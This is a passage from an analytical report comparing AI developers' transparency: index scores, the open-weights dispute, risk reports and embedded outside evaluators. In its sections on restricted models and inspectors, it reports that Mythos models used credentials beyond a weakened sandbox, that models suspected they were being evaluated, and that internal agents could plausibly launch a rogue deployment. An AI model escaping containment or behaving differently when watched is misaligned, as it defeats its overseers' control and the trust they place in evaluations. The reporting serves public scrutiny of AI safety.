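At 0.375 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, this comes to about 5,000 tonnes. A rival who could guess the type of chip could estimate the computing power from the emissions, but only roughly, because the FMTI asks for just one significant figure. Meta accepted that risk and reported 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nothing about environmental impact.

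Google gave a fuller explanation, arguing that competitors could combine figures for computing power with other facts to work out its approach, and that the figures could help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic was equally specific on one subject, the code and prompts for its risk tests. It keeps some of them private because they contain dangerous information, and because a test result is meaningless if the model saw the test in training. Those are good reasons, but they would not justify withholding the amount of data in Claude's training set.

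### How far to trust the scores

The 2025 edition was a harder test than the earlier ones. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. A company used to get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training, and Anthropic failed that item. Such changes could easily explain a drop of 5 or 6 points, like Anthropic's or Google's, but not Meta's 29-point drop, given how much less Meta published about Llama 4.

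The researchers also changed how they collected evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies used these to disclose things for the first time, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

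Anthropic submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the FMTI team wrote one for it. Companies in that position scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own. That gap probably overstates the disadvantage of not submitting a report, because secretive companies are also less likely to take part. Anthropic also discussed its draft scores with the team at length and could have supplied missing facts then, but it refused to do so for 27 items. It still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own reports, so its lead is unlikely to be a product of the method.

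Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. The Stanford centre also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, whose score of 95 points is the highest in the index's history. Google's modest score does not suggest favouritism. Readers who suspect it in IBM's case can check the score against IBM's answers, since the team publishes every company's answers.

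IBM's score also shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, though IBM had less to lose by doing so. It estimated that its model cost $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses, which have practical reasons to ask where a model's training data came from.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which all four companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute publishes only the averages. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

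| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

Ten indicators lie behind the grades for information sharing:

- Two concern documents about the model: its system prompt, and a specification of how it should behave.
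- Five concern voluntary commitments: reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the European Union's code of practice, the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the institute's own survey, and a public statement of October 2025 about superintelligence.
- Two concern risks and incidents: reporting serious incidents to governments, and openness about extreme risks.
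- One concerns the company's stance on AI safety regulation.

The domain's full title, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", describes it better than "information sharing" alone, because it covers more than what a company publishes. A company that lobbies against a safety law can lose credit even if it publishes the same documents as a company that supports the law. Meta's refusal to sign the European code presumably lowered its grade, although the refusal did not in itself withhold any information.

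None of the ten indicators covers training data, computing power or model size. Model weights affect the grade only indirectly, through an indicator elsewhere in the index about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training). Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train its safeguards away, so releasing weights, which earned Meta a point in the FMTI, may well have lowered its grade in this index.

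This index counts published safety research under existential safety, the domain about keeping control of very advanced AI. Research is one of four indicators there, along with the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. Because reviewers grade whole domains, research has no grade of its own. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic's technical research as one reason for its overall lead, yet the company got only a D+ in this domain. Reviewers doubted that interpretability, or monitoring a model's written reasoning, would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". They were grading whether anyone's methods would control such a system, so the grade measures little of how much each company publishes.

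OpenAI narrowly leads in risk assessment, though the letter grades are equal. The institute credits OpenAI's broader set of tests and the variety of outsiders who took part in them. Anthropic comes first in the other five domains, including safety frameworks, although the institute urged it to restore the pledge to pause that it weakened in its revised safety policy of February 2026.

Outsiders can recalculate Anthropic's score of 46 from the published items, but not its B+ in the AI Safety Index, which depends on private weights and judgements. That index is more useful as a summary of what seven informed people thought in mid-2026 than as a measure of disclosure.

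### A leader with less than half marks

Anthropic's two results are compatible because the indices measure different things. Without the 34 FMTI items about how companies built their models, Anthropic scores 43 out of 66, or 65%, and Meta scores 24. On those 34 items, Anthropic scores 3 and Meta scores 7, but the AI Safety Index does not cover them under information sharing. Anthropic publishes a lot about how Claude should behave, what could go wrong and what people use it for, but almost nothing that would help someone build a similar model.

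Its score on data, the lowest part of its total, may rise because of European law. Wan and colleagues matched their data items to the official template for the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires, and they expect companies to earn more of those points in later editions.

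## Model weights, restricted models and outside inspection in 2026

Model weights count for little in the FMTI, but in 2026 they caused the loudest public argument about Anthropic's openness. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model, and it is not known to have released those of its other language models, even the small ones in its interpretability papers.

### Meta closes one model and opens others

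In April, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta said it planned to open future versions and promised a full safety report later.

In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. It made them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Meta also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Commercial interest can evidently lead a company to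 release weights as well as to withhold them, and a company that is behind its competitors has less to lose by giving a model away.

OpenAI and Google still keep their flagship models closed, but have released the weights of smaller ones.

### The July letter

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation. Microsoft organised an open letter, dated 24 July, defending open weights. The letter argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models and fix their weaknesses.

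Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first 25 companies to sign. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had shortly before described both OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the total later passed 270, but Anthropic did not sign.

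Critics attribute this to self-interest. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, another investor, said open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, which quotes both men, adds that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, so Anthropic had itself been harmed commercially.

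Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He worries that developers of open-weight models can barely monitor how people use them or enforce safeguards, and can't withdraw the models after release.

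He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

The charge of self-interest is partly fair. Anthropic would gain from a crackdown on distillation, and probably from keeping chips out of China. But Amodei rejected the measure that would have helped his company most directly, a ban on Chinese models, and declining to sign a letter doesn't amount to asking for a ban.

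The Next Web raised the sharper objection that Anthropic had used much the same argument that defenders of open weights make against restricting Chinese models. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared service, so it switched both off worldwide. It protested that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article also gives Anthropic's best answer, which is that selling access to a model you still control is different from releasing a file that anyone can copy and modify forever.

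That answer works for Anthropic's strongest models but does not explain why the first Claude, released in March 2023, is still closed. Anyone can now download much stronger models, so releasing its weights would add little to what a criminal can already do. If the model has no dangerous capabilities, an open version would be a public good by Amodei's test. Releasing the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet might be slightly riskier, but it would let outsiders rerun the experiments behind *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models more freely.

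Anthropic may have other reasons for keeping its old models closed. Releasing the weights would reveal a model's size and architecture, which Anthropic treats as trade secrets, and could expose private text that the model memorised from its training data. Anthropic has not publicly given either reason. Perhaps nobody there has thought the benefit worth the effort. Amodei's statement about safety is not enough to establish why the models remain closed.

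### Showing what a model can do without releasing it

Anthropic handles its Mythos models differently from its ordinary products. Through Project Glasswing, it gives vetted organisations early access to its models so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. In an October reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the safety decisions that had been very costly to the company.

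The public still learns a fair amount about these models without having access to them. In November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported tests of Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

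Anthropic also publishes work by models that it identifies only as internal. In October 2026 it released *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, about the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-term clauses can be true. The paper refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving 3-SAT always takes exponential time. Anthropic said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, again with results from an internal model. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

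Anthropic was more cautious about demonstrating frontier capabilities in 2023. It now says publicly that it has a model capable of overturning a central assumption of computer science, but not how it made that model. This is more consistent with the wording of its publication rule than with the worry about racing that motivated the rule.

Anthropic has a defence in each case. OpenAI released its own refutation of the hypothesis in October, so rivals learned little from Anthropic's. People who protect data need to know about a new attack on the codes they plan to use. A computer can check the proofs in the lattice papers, so mathematicians don't need access to the model to trust the theorems, but they have to take Anthropic's word for how much the model did alone.

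### Reports on risk and automation

In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic promises to produce a risk report every three to six months. In these reports, the company argues that its models, including unreleased ones, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic sends fuller versions to METR, which has been a critical reviewer.

The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and faulted both the argument and the survey of Anthropic's staff behind it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the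 public report.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

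In September Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI was doing. Claude led 26% of the measured AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). "Led" means that Claude does most of the work while a person sets a broad goal and supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and operated fully autonomously in none of it.

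According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of task and a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. An obvious weakness of this method is that Claude models assess Claude's own role. Anthropic also concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. The 26% figure is therefore rough, but an increase from under 1% in six months is probably too large to be only a product of the ratings.

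According to the same release, about 30,000 AI agents were at work inside Anthropic at any moment. In August they took more than a billion actions, and a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. The release also states that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety research in one week of July.

The three rivals have published nothing as systematic. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, but admitted that people often had to step in on tasks longer than four hours. The same report describes Google DeepMind's statement that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, proposed a circuit design for Google's next AI chip. These milestones and anecdotes cannot show a trend. No comparable figures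 from Meta are known. OpenAI did release data in November on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called this "an excellent sign".

### What outside inspectors may see and publish

METR inspected all four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

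None of the companies could veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is of little use for ranking them. Google DeepMind and Meta are not known to have any closer arrangement, such as evaluators working inside the company.

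Anthropic's record with government inspectors is mixed. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and reported in December that in 96% of cases the model had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and giving inspectors access doesn't by itself solve that problem.

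Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. In September, Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. They may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

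METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the public can get from such access. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

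This applies the 2023 argument to an inspector's report, and it is partly convincing because METR had seen details of training and computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was at least free to say which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. The assessment began in August, before the embedded team arrived, so later reports will better show how narrow the redactions are.

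In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's criticism of the risk reports is decent evidence against the objection about social ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority.

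OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms differ in other ways:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
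| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
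| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI's general terms; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

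OpenAI's terms do contain some protections. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable, and Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR may also get more direct access to the models at OpenAI than it had when it assessed Anthropic's research speed. For that assessment, it used records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. But METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models in its published estimate of the pace of progress, whereas Transluce can publish nothing about the models that OpenAI keeps internal.
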